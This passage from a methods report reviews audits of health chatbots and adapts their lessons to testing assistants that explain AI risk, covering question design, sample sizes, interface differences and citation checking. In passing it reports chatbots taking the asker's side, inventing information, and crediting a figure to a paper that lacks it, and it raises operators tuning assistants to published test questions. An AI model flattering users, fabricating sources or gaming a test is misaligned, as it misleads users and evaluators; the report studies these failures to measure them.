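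None of the 42 papers mentions training the raters. In one study, the raters' scores for the same answers were up to 60 points apart, almost the full width of the scale. Whittaker and Sun rated the overall certainty of the evidence as "very low".

### Good scores, missing dates

Audits published in 2026 cover newer models and usually describe their methods in more detail. Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, tested ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on intermittent fasting for people with chronic kidney disease, a topic with little research behind it. Two kidney specialists wrote 25 questions, and the team put each one to both chatbots twice, at least a day apart. On DISCERN, ChatGPT averaged 4.2 out of 5 and Claude 4.1. Both scored lowest, at 2.9 and 3.0, on the DISCERN item, one of sixteen, that rates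 whether it is clear when the information was produced.

Even those two scores look too high. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Yumrukuz Şenel, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), five lung specialists rated answers about a fatal lung disease from ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and cites what it finds. All four got a median of 1 for dates. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four products on injuries to a cartilage in the wrist, and all 44 answers got a 1. Shah and colleagues' score of nearly 4 out of 5 for clear sources is also hard to justify under DISCERN's guidance, because they explained that the answers lacked explicit citations.

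The contrast between accuracy and checkability was sharpest in the lung audit. ChatGPT's answers to six questions got a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy and agreement with guidelines, but 0 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmarks (authorship, sources, ownership and dates). This is possible because a chatbot can repeat what the guidelines recommend without naming them. A lung specialist can recognise such an answer as correct, but a patient can't and is given no source to check.

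Whether an answer names sources depends heavily on the product. On 1 July 2026, Luo, Cao and Ding collected 60 chatbot answers about phimosis, a tight foreskin, for *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* (2026). All 15 answers from Perplexity and 14 of the 15 from Copilot met the JAMA benchmark for sources, but no answer from ChatGPT or Gemini did. None of the 60 met the other three benchmarks. A month later, Ying and colleagues found source links in 1 of ChatGPT's 11 answers and 5 of Copilot's 11, so a product that can cite sources doesn't always do it.

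The evidence on whether chatbots mention uncertainty is more mixed. When the lung specialists rated answers about treatments, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity got a median of 2 out of 5 for mentioning areas of uncertainty, and Copilot got 4. In the kidney audit, ChatGPT got 4.2 and Claude got 4.4. ChatGPT acknowledged gaps in the evidence in 84% of its answers, and Claude did so in 88%. Perhaps chatbots mention uncertainty more readily when the lack of evidence is the main thing to know about a topic. But the kidney specialists may have been lenient here too, and Shah and colleagues didn't measure how well the two specialists agreed.

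An answer can do harm by leaving out doubts, even if every sentence in it is defensible. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards*, a 2026 review of chatbots' answers about straightening teeth, reports that openly dangerous advice was uncommon. Several of the studies it covers instead found missing warnings, oversimplification and confident wording without the necessary qualifications.

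### Why the rankings change

The table shows DISCERN totals for the four products that appear in most of the recent audits. One of these audits, *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues, 2026), put ten questions to five chatbots and had two urologists rate the answers. Claude, which the table omits, came last with 52.5. Another, *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), asked 17 questions about primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. The prostate cancer figures are means of the two urologists' scores, and the table's other figures are medians.

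| Audit | Questions rated | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, September 2025 | 1, on treatment | 40 | 51 | 46 | 55 |
| Prostate cancer, January 2026 | 10 | 60 | 61 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Phimosis, 1 July 2026 | 15 | 39 | 45 | 39 | 43 |
| Aldosteronism, 27 July 2026 | 17 | 33 | 43 | 36 | 42 |
| Aldosteronism, treatment only | 2 of the 17 | 49 | 48.5 | 51 | 53 |
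| Wrist cartilage, 3 August 2026 | 11 | 35 | 40 | 36 | 38 |

Perplexity ranks first for lung disease and last of these four for prostate cancer. Copilot ranks first on the aldosteronism questions overall but last on the two about treatment. The totals also vary too much to be explained by differences between the products alone. ChatGPT's total of 33 in July 2026 is far below the average of 49 that Whittaker and Sun calculated for the weaker group of chatbots in 2023, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have become so much worse.

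New chatbot versions explain some changes between audits, but not the reversal within the aldosteronism audit, because Chen and colleagues collected all the answers on one day. The difference there lies in the questions, though two treatment questions are far too few to establish a new ranking.

The three audits from the summer of 2026 had fairly similar results, with Copilot first and Perplexity second in each. ChatGPT and Gemini had the same version labels throughout, so the agreement may reflect real differences between the products. It may also reflect shared methods, because all three teams took their questions from Google search data, asked each question once, had two raters score the answers, and left the source links visible. Ying and colleagues found no significant difference in DISCERN scores between any two of the products.

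Al-Khanaty and colleagues removed the links and product names so that the urologists wouldn't know which chatbot had written an answer. This protects against biased ratings, but it also removes some of what DISCERN's questions on sources are meant to measure. Removing the links partly explains the low scores for sources in that audit, but it doesn't explain why Copilot ranked first. It probably lowered Perplexity's scores the most, because Perplexity cites sources most consistently.

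A ranking can also depend on who rates the answers and how their scores are combined. One urologist gave Gemini 52 and the other gave it 61, a gap about as wide as the one between the best and worst of the five chatbots. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* (Polat, Koncalıoğlu and colleagues, 2026), four surgeons rated answers about knee pain from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models' median scores were less than two points apart. When the team averaged the surgeons' scores for each answer, GPT-5 was significantly worse than the other three (p = 0.002 for the overall difference between models). When they used the median of the surgeons' scores instead, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.381). For Grok 4, the intraclass correlation was −0.304, which means the surgeons disagreed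 with each other more than the answers differed.

Rankings also depend on the test. Copilot came second on DISCERN but last when the lung specialists gave each answer a single mark for overall quality. ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were almost level in the kidney audit, but in *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes*, ChatGPT-5 did best of six models on 200 multiple-choice questions and Claude was among the weaker three.

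The evidence is strongest that questions and raters affect rankings, because changing either one changed the order of the same products. Versions matter too. In the gestational diabetes audit, ChatGPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o on the same multiple-choice questions. But each audit in the table tested only one version of each product, so none can show how much an update changes a DISCERN ranking. A lead of a few points in a single audit is therefore a poor reason to choose one assistant over another.

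### What a total score hides

Ying and colleagues also checked the 44 answers on wrist injuries for errors. Copilot, which had the highest DISCERN score, made inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of its 11 answers, as did Gemini. ChatGPT, which had the lowest score, made no such statements, and neither did Perplexity. Eleven answers per product are too few to rank the products by accuracy, but someone who relied on DISCERN here would have picked Copilot over two chatbots with no errors found.

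A DISCERN total can also be low because the form doesn't suit the question. Seven of its 16 items concern treatment, and Chen and colleagues gave a 1 on each of these that an answer didn't address. But 15 of the 17 aldosteronism questions were not about treatment; one was "What is aldosterone and how is it related to hyperaldosteronism?" A perfect answer with no reason to mention treatment would get 40 points for reliability (8 × 5), 7 for treatment (7 × 1) and at most 5 for the overall rating. Its total would be at most 52 out of 80, just inside the "good" band.

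Chen and colleagues note that DISCERN has no "not applicable" option, though its handbook allows raters to skip items. They warn against using scores on the full set to compare overall quality. Yumrukuz Şenel and colleagues avoided the problem of items that don't apply by using DISCERN only for their question about treatments. The adapted form has the same problem when a tester asks an assistant "What does alignment mean?", because a good answer needn't describe any route to catastrophe.

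Most audits also rely on one answer to each question, but Shah and colleagues repeated their questions. ChatGPT and Claude both scored 42 out of 50 for accuracy in the first round. In the second, ChatGPT scored 46 and Claude 44. ChatGPT's 4-point gain between rounds was twice its second-round lead over Claude. An audit with only one of these rounds would have reported either a tie or a narrow win for ChatGPT, depending on the round.

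None of the 42 studies that Whittaker and Sun combined included a follow-up question. A low score for an omission may therefore be too harsh if a follow-up would have produced the missing information, though it is fair for readers who don't know what to ask.

### What the papers leave out

Many audits recorded too little to be repeated. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found by October 2023, almost all of them about ChatGPT. Only one fully described the version of the model, 39.4% gave the date of questioning, and 65% used subjective measures to decide whether the chatbot had succeeded.

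Readers can tell little from a product's name alone about what researchers tested. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, an audit on vitamin D deficiency in children, points out that the same chatbot name may cover different models over time. The dates researchers give can also be wrong. Al-Khanaty and colleagues date their study to January 2025, but they tested ChatGPT 5.2, used search data up to December 2025 and give January 2026 as the date of access, so the January 2025 date is presumably a mistake.

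Some of these gaps remain in later studies. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers on health. Most panels had five members or fewer, usually clinicians from a single specialty. Only 4 studies explicitly judged whether the information was up to date, and only 8 checked whether a model answered consistently when asked again. So the missing dates that DISCERN exposes may have gone unnoticed in many studies that used other criteria.

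CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, builds on Huo and colleagues' review. According to *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025), 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, rated possible items in two rounds. A panel of 48 then settled on 12 items with 39 subitems. The table gives the requirements that matter most for testing an assistant, with an example of each from the audits above.

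| Subject | What researchers should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, and date of release or last update | Chen and colleagues could name the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but Copilot and Perplexity didn't display theirs. |
| Questions | Their origin, who worked on them, and the full wording | Ying and colleagues typed in search terms such as "tfcc tear" unchanged. |
| Questioning | Route of access, day, city and country, and whether each question had its own chat | Luo and colleagues give the day and the country but had not recorded whether web search was on. |
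| Answers | Every answer in full | Polat and colleagues published all of theirs. |
| Standard | What counts as a successful answer | Shah and colleagues compared answers with published research and kidney guidelines. |
| Raters | Their number and background, and whether they knew which chatbot they were rating | Al-Khanaty and colleagues used two urologists who didn't know. |
| Errors | How answers departed from the standard, and any that were harmful, biased or misleading | Ying and colleagues found misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers and no potentially harmful advice. |

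Under CHART, researchers should also report the reasoning behind their sample size, their sources of funding and any conflicts of interest. Funding and conflicts of interest matter more for AI risk than for wrist injuries, because many people who would test an assistant on AI risk have a position on it.

A study can follow CHART and still be poorly designed. The Collaborative calls CHART a reporting guideline, not a tool for appraising studies, and adds that no appraisal tool exists for studies of this kind. *Performance of large language models in reporting oral health concerns*, on the side effects of treatment for head and neck cancer, follows the guideline and gives the dates of questioning, the two German cities and the original German prompt. Because it reports its methods, readers can also see that its test questions may differ from those real patients would ask. The researchers had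 no list of patients' most common questions, so they asked ChatGPT and Gemini for one and used the resulting 40 questions to test eight models.

### What carries over to AI risk

The findings on dates and sources should carry over because they depend on how the products write and display answers, not on the medical subject matter. Dates may matter even more for AI risk, where opinions can shift as the technology changes. The sample answer dates none of its sources, so it scores 1 on the form's question about dates. A reader can't tell that the researchers' 5% comes from a 2023 survey or that the superforecasters gave their figures in 2022. The sample answer would probably still earn a point on the JAMA benchmarks for naming sources. That total of 1 out of 4 would equal the best median in the recent audits, even though statement 6 presents an unsourced 10% as the true probability.

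The problems with rankings probably also apply to assistants that explain AI risk. If trained doctors can reverse the order of chatbots by reading the same answers differently, raters with opposing views on AI risk can presumably do so too. But the medical results themselves, such as the 57% of tests that reached "good" and the rarity of dangerous advice, are not evidence of how an assistant handles a question on extinction.

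The kidney audit is the closest medical parallel, because the researchers chose a topic with little evidence. It suggests that assistants can admit to gaps in knowledge. But an assistant that readily says "there are few studies" may still describe a dispute between experts badly. The audit didn't test this, because the chatbots didn't have to represent two camps that disagreed about the same evidence.

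Accuracy scores carry over least to catastrophic risks, because there is no guideline for the probability of extinction. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, an audit on nerve pain from diabetes, five reviewers compared 300 answers with medical guidelines, using six elements for each of 60 questions. They agreed closely on how well the answers matched the guidelines, with an intraclass correlation of 0.874. Written guidelines probably helped, since a reviewer could look for a particular recommendation instead of relying on personal opinion. Even in medicine, by Yang and colleagues' count, only 12 of the 71 studies explicitly judged agreement with guidelines.

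An accuracy scale copied from medicine could penalize a correct answer about AI risk. Shah and colleagues gave 2 points for full agreement with the literature or guidelines, but only 1 for correctly acknowledging that evidence was limited or absent. Both chatbots scored lowest on sex differences in how fasting affects people with kidney disease, about which almost nothing has been published. On that scale, an assistant that correctly said nobody can calculate the probability of extinction would get half marks. A scale for AI risk should give that answer full marks and give no marks to "The true probability is about 10%."

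## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The medical audits ranked the same chatbots differently partly because they asked different questions. Someone testing assistants on AI risk should therefore choose the questions before seeing any answers, and include questions that test for different kinds of failure. For example, an assistant that defines terms well may still invent an answer when the collection it draws on has nothing on the subject.

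### Seven types of question

| Type | Example | What a good answer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "What is an existential risk?" | Give the meaning and make clear that it covers more than extinction. |
| Report of findings | "What did AI researchers say about extinction in the 2023 survey?" | Give the figures, who answered, and how the survey worded the question. |
| Forecast | "When will AI be able to do all of an AI researcher's work?" | Name the forecasters, date their forecasts and state which event each one means. |
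| Disputed argument | "Would a very capable AI resist being switched off?" | Go through the steps of the argument and the main objections, with the people who hold each view. |
| Policy | "Should governments pause the development of more powerful AI?" | Separate the likely effects of a pause from the question of whether they are worth the cost. |
| False premise | "Why did the 2022 forecasting tournament find extinction likely?" | Correct the premise (the medians were 3% and 0.4%), then describe what the tournament found. |
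| No answer in the collection | "What did OpenAI's board say about extinction at its last meeting?" | Admit that no available document covers this, and label anything related as only related. |

The question behind the sample answer, "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", is a forecast.

Scoring rules from other subjects can penalize good answers to some of these question types. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions about British public services. It counted replies as non-answers if they gave opposing perspectives, or pointed out a mistaken assumption without then answering the question. That makes sense for child benefit, where the government sets the rules. On AI risk, the same scoring rule would count a good reply to a disputed argument as a non-answer.

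In their basic test, none of the eleven models declined more than 1.4% of the questions. But every question came from a government page that contained the answer, so the test couldn't show whether a model declines when it should. Testers therefore have to add questions that have no answer in the sources a chatbot can use. For Stampy, they can look for gaps in the published collection. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, the forum thread that announced AISafety.info's chatbot, one user noted that the chatbot seemed to be missing some relevant sites. A general chatbot can search the whole web, so its unanswerable questions have to be about matters with no public record.

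An assistant's overall failure rate also depends on the mix of question types. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of definitions and 40% of disputed arguments. It would fail on 12% of a set with 80 definitions and 20 disputed arguments, but on 22.5% of a set with 50 of each. Every assistant in a comparison should get the same mix, and the test report should state the mix.

### Where the questions come from

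An operator's logs contain the questions people ask, in their own words. In June 2024, one visitor asked Stampy why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective. Another, a game programmer, wanted advice about moving into AI safety, a question that a list about risk would probably have left out. But logs cover only the people who found the site, and the site influences what they type. The operator of the persuasion chatbot invites visitors to explain why they don't expect AI to kill everyone, so the chatbot's logs presumably contain more objections than people would raise unprompted. Outsiders also rarely get to see logs.

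Search data, which three of the medical audits used, is available to outsiders and covers far more people. But people type fragments into a search engine, while they often write a chatbot a whole paragraph. Popular searches also follow the news, so a set drawn from searches in September 2026 would probably contain many questions about one resignation and one 10% estimate.

Experts can write questions that deliberately cover a subject. For the first trials of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about tax, benefits and other services, content designers wrote questions and ideal answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024). But careful experts are unlikely to write the ambiguous or inappropriate questions that some real users ask. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first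 generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that when real users tried the assistant, it invented information in a few cases, mostly in reply to such questions. As with scoring criteria, both sides of the AI-risk dispute should contribute questions, because one expert might ask why people couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off, and another might ask whether companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products.

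Language models can write many questions quickly. Majithia and colleagues had a model write nine questions with answers for each of 2,781 government pages, and 22,066 pairs remained after cleaning. Model-written questions tend to be grammatical and full of keywords, while people ramble or leave out context. To counter this, the researchers modelled the style on real posts from online forums. The choice of topics is harder to correct, because a model given a page writes questions that the page answers. If a tester generated questions from Stampy's collection, any subject that AISafety.info had neglected would also be missing from the test.

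A sensible compromise is to take the wording of questions from logs or public forums where possible, and to have experts from opposing sides add the types of question that are missing, especially those with false premises. Models can then help rephrase the questions.

### How many questions

A tester has to define failure before counting failures. If a score of 1 or 2 on the form's uncertainty question is a failure, the sample answer fails.

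Suppose an assistant fails on 20 of 100 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a rate as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of questions. In this example, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 8 percentage points either way, so the assistant's underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving the margin would take 400 questions. The formula treats the questions as a random draw from all those the tester might have asked, so the margin accounts for chance in the draw but not for bias in how the tester chose the questions.

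Comparing two assistants takes more. Suppose one really fails on 20% of questions and the other on 10%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of questions for each assistant is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.1² ≈ 196,

or about 200. With only 100 questions each, the chance of detecting the difference drops to about one in two. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this calculation automatically.

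That figure applies when each assistant gets its own questions. Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference question by question, which removes some of the noise if both tend to fail the same ones. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, about 100 questions would be enough. The correlation is unknown before a pilot test, so planning for 200 is safer.

Even 200 questions give only a rough estimate of the failure rate for each type. Split evenly over seven types, they come to about 29 each, and a failure rate of 20% on 29 questions has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

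If an assistant answers a question in much the same way every time, repeated runs add almost no information, so asking 20 questions five times each is less informative than asking 100 questions once. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for this loss, called the design effect. It is 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs per question and *ρ* measures how alike the runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five runs and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 answers count as about 33 independent ones and the margin of error is 14 points instead of 8. If the runs always agree, the 100 answers count as only 20, and the margin is about 18 points.

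The same applies to similar questions, such as several about one document or pairs that differ only in wording or side. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the naive one.

Repeated runs still help show whether an assistant is consistent. A 20% failure rate could mean that it always fails on the same fifth of the questions, or that it fails on every question one time in five. In the first case, the operator could fill the gaps, but in the second, users can't rely on any answer. An evaluator can limit the extra work by asking 200 questions once and repeating only 20 of them four more times, for 280 answers in total. Only the first run of each question counts towards the failure rate.

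### Collecting the answers

Researchers often test a model through its programming interface (API), which lets software send it questions, but the public uses a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other layers. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 points lower on the public sites, and answers to repeated questions agreed less often. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was on a test of whether a model takes the side of whoever is asking, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on the public site. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to the API tests didn't close the accuracy gap.

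No fixed correction would remove the gap between API and website answers, because it can go either way. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on the website, but ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Companies don't reveal exactly which model each one uses, so some of these differences may be between models. Whatever the cause, a judgment about what the public gets should be based on answers collected through the public interface.

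Wang and colleagues' procedure is mostly worth copying. They created new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, opened a new conversation for every question, ran each question five times and sent it to all the systems within seconds. They also turned web search off where they could, which doesn't suit a test of explanations because raters need to check the sources that search supplies. The tester should leave search at its default setting and record that setting. The persuasion chatbot asks for the user's age and profession and adapts its answers to them, so the tester should give the same invented details to every assistant that asks.

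If the terms of service forbid automated questioning, somebody has to paste the questions in by hand. At three minutes per question, putting 200 questions to each of two assistants takes 20 hours. It is best to alternate between the assistants, so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only one of them. Kirgis and colleagues found that the behaviour of one API model had reversed completely when they tested it again two months later. Evaluators should therefore record the version and date with every answer, along with where and how they accessed the assistant, which are also items on the *CHART Checklist*.

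Comparisons between assistants are fairer when the follow-up questions are fixed. Kirgis and colleagues used a simulated user that reacted to each reply, which is realistic, but two assistants tested that way soon get different questions. After the sample answer, the tester might ask "Where does the 10% come from?" The assistant could give a real source, withdraw the figure or invent a source. Raters should score this reply separately from the first answer, because many readers will never ask a follow-up question.

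For a RAG assistant, the retrieved passages are as important as the answer. Statement 2 of the sample answer, "Most experts therefore dismiss the risk", cites a survey paper. If the retrieved passage contains only the survey's median, the model added the conclusion. If the passage came from a commentator who drew that conclusion, the fault is in the choice of documents or the search. An operator can log the passages. An outsider usually sees only links, and should save a copy of each linked page on the day they collect the answer.

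### Keeping some questions private

An operator who knows the questions can prepare for them. AISafety.info could do this easily, because its policy is to serve a human-written answer wherever one exists. Published questions can also end up in the text companies use to train their models. Majithia and colleagues therefore published three parts of their question set and kept a fourth private.

A tester with 200 questions could publish a random 100 and keep the rest secret. If an assistant later did much better on the published questions, its operator had probably tuned it to them. At failure rates around 20%, though, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

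Using a private question in a test can reveal it to the assistant's operator. AISafety.info's team says in *AI Safety Chatbot* that it has logs of everything, which would include any question a tester types into Stampy. The private half of the questions therefore needs replacing after each test, and the tester can then publish the old ones so that others can check the scoring.

### How the British government tested GOV.UK Chat

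GOV.UK Chat is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) assistant that answers only from guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs it, began testing it internally in 2023, then tried it with a dozen users and invited 1,000 more. Experts who rated a sample of answers found them not accurate enough for the site.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a phone app, and staff reviewed the answers to the 1,338 that were within the assistant's scope.

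The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists the six criteria its team used: groundedness (close to what this report calls faithfulness), relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability, and safety for the government's reputation. Each change had to aim to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. The team's software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, compares expected with actual output for one component at a time, which helps show whether the search or the writing is at fault.

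Failures in testing led to several changes. In the first trial, some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long for the model, so the program now splits pages at their headings. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased the question, and the assistant now asks what they mean. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance.

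The service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. It doesn't say which questions produced each accuracy figure, so a change in the questions may explain part of the rise. If the 90% counts only questions that got an answer, about 79% of questions within scope got an accurate answer. DSIT, the department responsible for the system, says in its official record of the system that the sets of test questions with ideal answers are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

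Users' opinions hardly changed over the same period. In the first trial, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the later app survey, the figures were 73% and 64%. That survey apparently had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. Still, there is no sign that users noticed the improvement in accuracy, so their ratings can't replace checking the answers.

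The assistant became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026. In the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the assistant performed as well as it had in the pilot. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the assistant experimental and described on-screen instructions to check answers against the sources.

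Someone testing assistants on AI risk can write ideal answers, as the content designers did, to questions about definitions and survey results. For a disputed argument, the tester can only list the positions and reasons a good answer has to include.

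## Checking statements against their sources

Raters can check faithfulness using the saved answers and copies of the linked pages. They split each answer into statements, note which source each statement cites, read the sources, record whether they support the statements, and count the results. People who disagree completely about AI risk should still be able to agree on these checks, because they can look for the same sentence in the same document.

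### Splitting the answer

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that one answer can mix well-supported and badly supported statements, and that a single verdict on the whole answer can't separate them. The rater therefore has to divide the answer into statements, and it isn't always obvious where to divide it. Statement 2 of the sample answer, "Most experts therefore dismiss the risk", makes a claim about experts, and the word "therefore" adds a claim that the survey's median shows it. A rater who counted these as two statements would record an extra failure for the same sentence. The scoring below counts the sentence as one statement. Either choice is defensible if the tester writes the rule down first and applies it to every assistant.

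Splitting an answer into statements can change its meaning. A rater can't check statement 3, "Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10–20%", without replacing "it" with "the probability that AI causes human extinction". Conditions are even easier to lose. "If companies race to build such systems, a takeover is likely" is one statement, and a rater who splits it at the comma will check a prediction that the assistant didn't make. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares long research reports and stores each claim with its conditions and the passages it comes from. A rater can usefully do the same in a spreadsheet.

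A link at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or several. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every preceding sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own, while *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. The two rules give the same result for the sample answer because each link follows its own statement. But if the link to the tournament report came after statement 6 instead of statement 4, it would cover statements 4, 5 and 6 under the first rule. Under the second, it would cover only statement 6, leaving statement 4, the only one the report supports, without a citation.

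### Reading the sources

A citation raises three questions, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. For existence and support, *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, has a code with four outcomes:

- The source is real and contains the information.
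- The source is real but doesn't contain the information.
- The link leads to a different source from the one named, but that source contains the information.
- The source is invented and the information isn't there.

The persuasion chatbot's 69%, which it credited to a real paper that didn't contain the figure, has the second outcome.

A source can also support a claim only in part, so a support rate means little without the rule used to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues put 222 computer-written questions about medical guidelines to fourteen models and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. An automated judge then decided whether the quotations supported each claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. For Claude Opus 5, 97.7% of claims passed the lenient rule, which accepts full or partial support, and 37.1% passed the strict rule, which accepts only full support.

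When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotations in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found most of the missing support, and the share of fully supported statements rose to 85.1%. So a rater who wants to know whether the source supports a statement has to read beyond the passage that the assistant quotes. Copying the deciding sentence into the rating sheet also helps, because a second rater can then dispute the verdict without repeating the search.

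Raters need a rule for cited pages they can't open. Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations, the rater can't open 15 of the pages, and 60 of the other 85 support their statements. Citation accuracy is 60% if the rater counts the unreadable pages as failures and 71% (60 of 85) if the rater leaves them out. One reason to count a dead link as a failure is that readers can't use it to check the statement. But a paywalled paper may well support the statement, so the fairest solution is to report the number of unreadable pages separately.

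### Scoring the sample answer

Three measures summarise the rater's notes:

- Citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations.
- Share of unsupported statements = statements that none of the answer's sources supports / all statements.
- Citation completeness = citations whose source supports the statement / all pairs of a statement and a listed source that supports it.

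Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Both are 0 otherwise. Citation accuracy is Σ*c*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ*c*ᵢⱼ, and completeness is Σ*c*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢⱼ / Σ*s*ᵢⱼ. A statement is unsupported if its row of *s* contains only zeros.

| No. | Cited source | What the rater finds | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey paper | The median is 5%, but for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Fails | Passes |
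| 2 | Survey paper | Nothing about most experts dismissing the risk | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Axios report | Hinton's range of 10–20% | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | Tournament report | Medians of 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | None | No support in the other sources | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| 6 | None | No support in the other sources | Unsupported | Unsupported |

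Citation accuracy is 2 of 4 (50%) under the strict rule and 3 of 4 (75%) under the lenient one. The share of unsupported statements is 4 of 6 (67%) under the strict rule and 3 of 6 (50%) under the lenient one.

The difference comes entirely from statement 1. The survey's 5% includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. A consistent respondent can't give extinction alone a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment together, so the survey supports "at most 5%", not "5%". A lenient rater can reasonably say that the assistant found the right survey and the right number. But a large part of the dispute about AI risk is over which outcomes the number covers, so a test report should give the strict score first, with the lenient score beside it.

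Statement 2 fails under both rules because a person who gives a 5% chance of extinction may be very worried about it. Statement 3 passes, assuming the Axios report gives Hinton's range for extinction. If the range is for a loss of human control, a strict rater would fail the statement. Statement 4 uses the present tense, "give", for figures from 2022. Raters already deduct points for missing dates under question 5, so they don't fail the statement for this in the source check. They would fail "superforecasters now give", because a report from 2022 can't support a claim about the present.

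Completeness measures whether the assistant cited all the support it had. If each source in the sample answer supports no statement other than the one citing it, completeness is 2 of 2 or 3 of 3, which is 100% under either rule. An answer can therefore have perfect completeness while half of its citations fail, so it should not be judged by completeness alone. If the Axios report also gave the survey's median, the lenient figure would drop to 3 of 4. Many papers instead report *citation recall*, the share of statements that their own citations support, which is 2 of 6 or 3 of 6 for the sample answer.

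Four citations are too few to judge an assistant, so the tester has to combine many answers. If one answer's only citation is correct and another answer has three correct citations out of nine, averaging the two answers' scores gives 67%, while pooling the citations gives 40%. Pooling lets the answers with the most citations dominate, while averaging gives every answer equal weight, so the tester has to state which method they used.

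Checking citations takes time. In a similar task in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), people needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that rate, checking 200 answers with four citations each would take 133 hours. Checking one randomly chosen citation from each of 100 answers would take about 17 hours, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE

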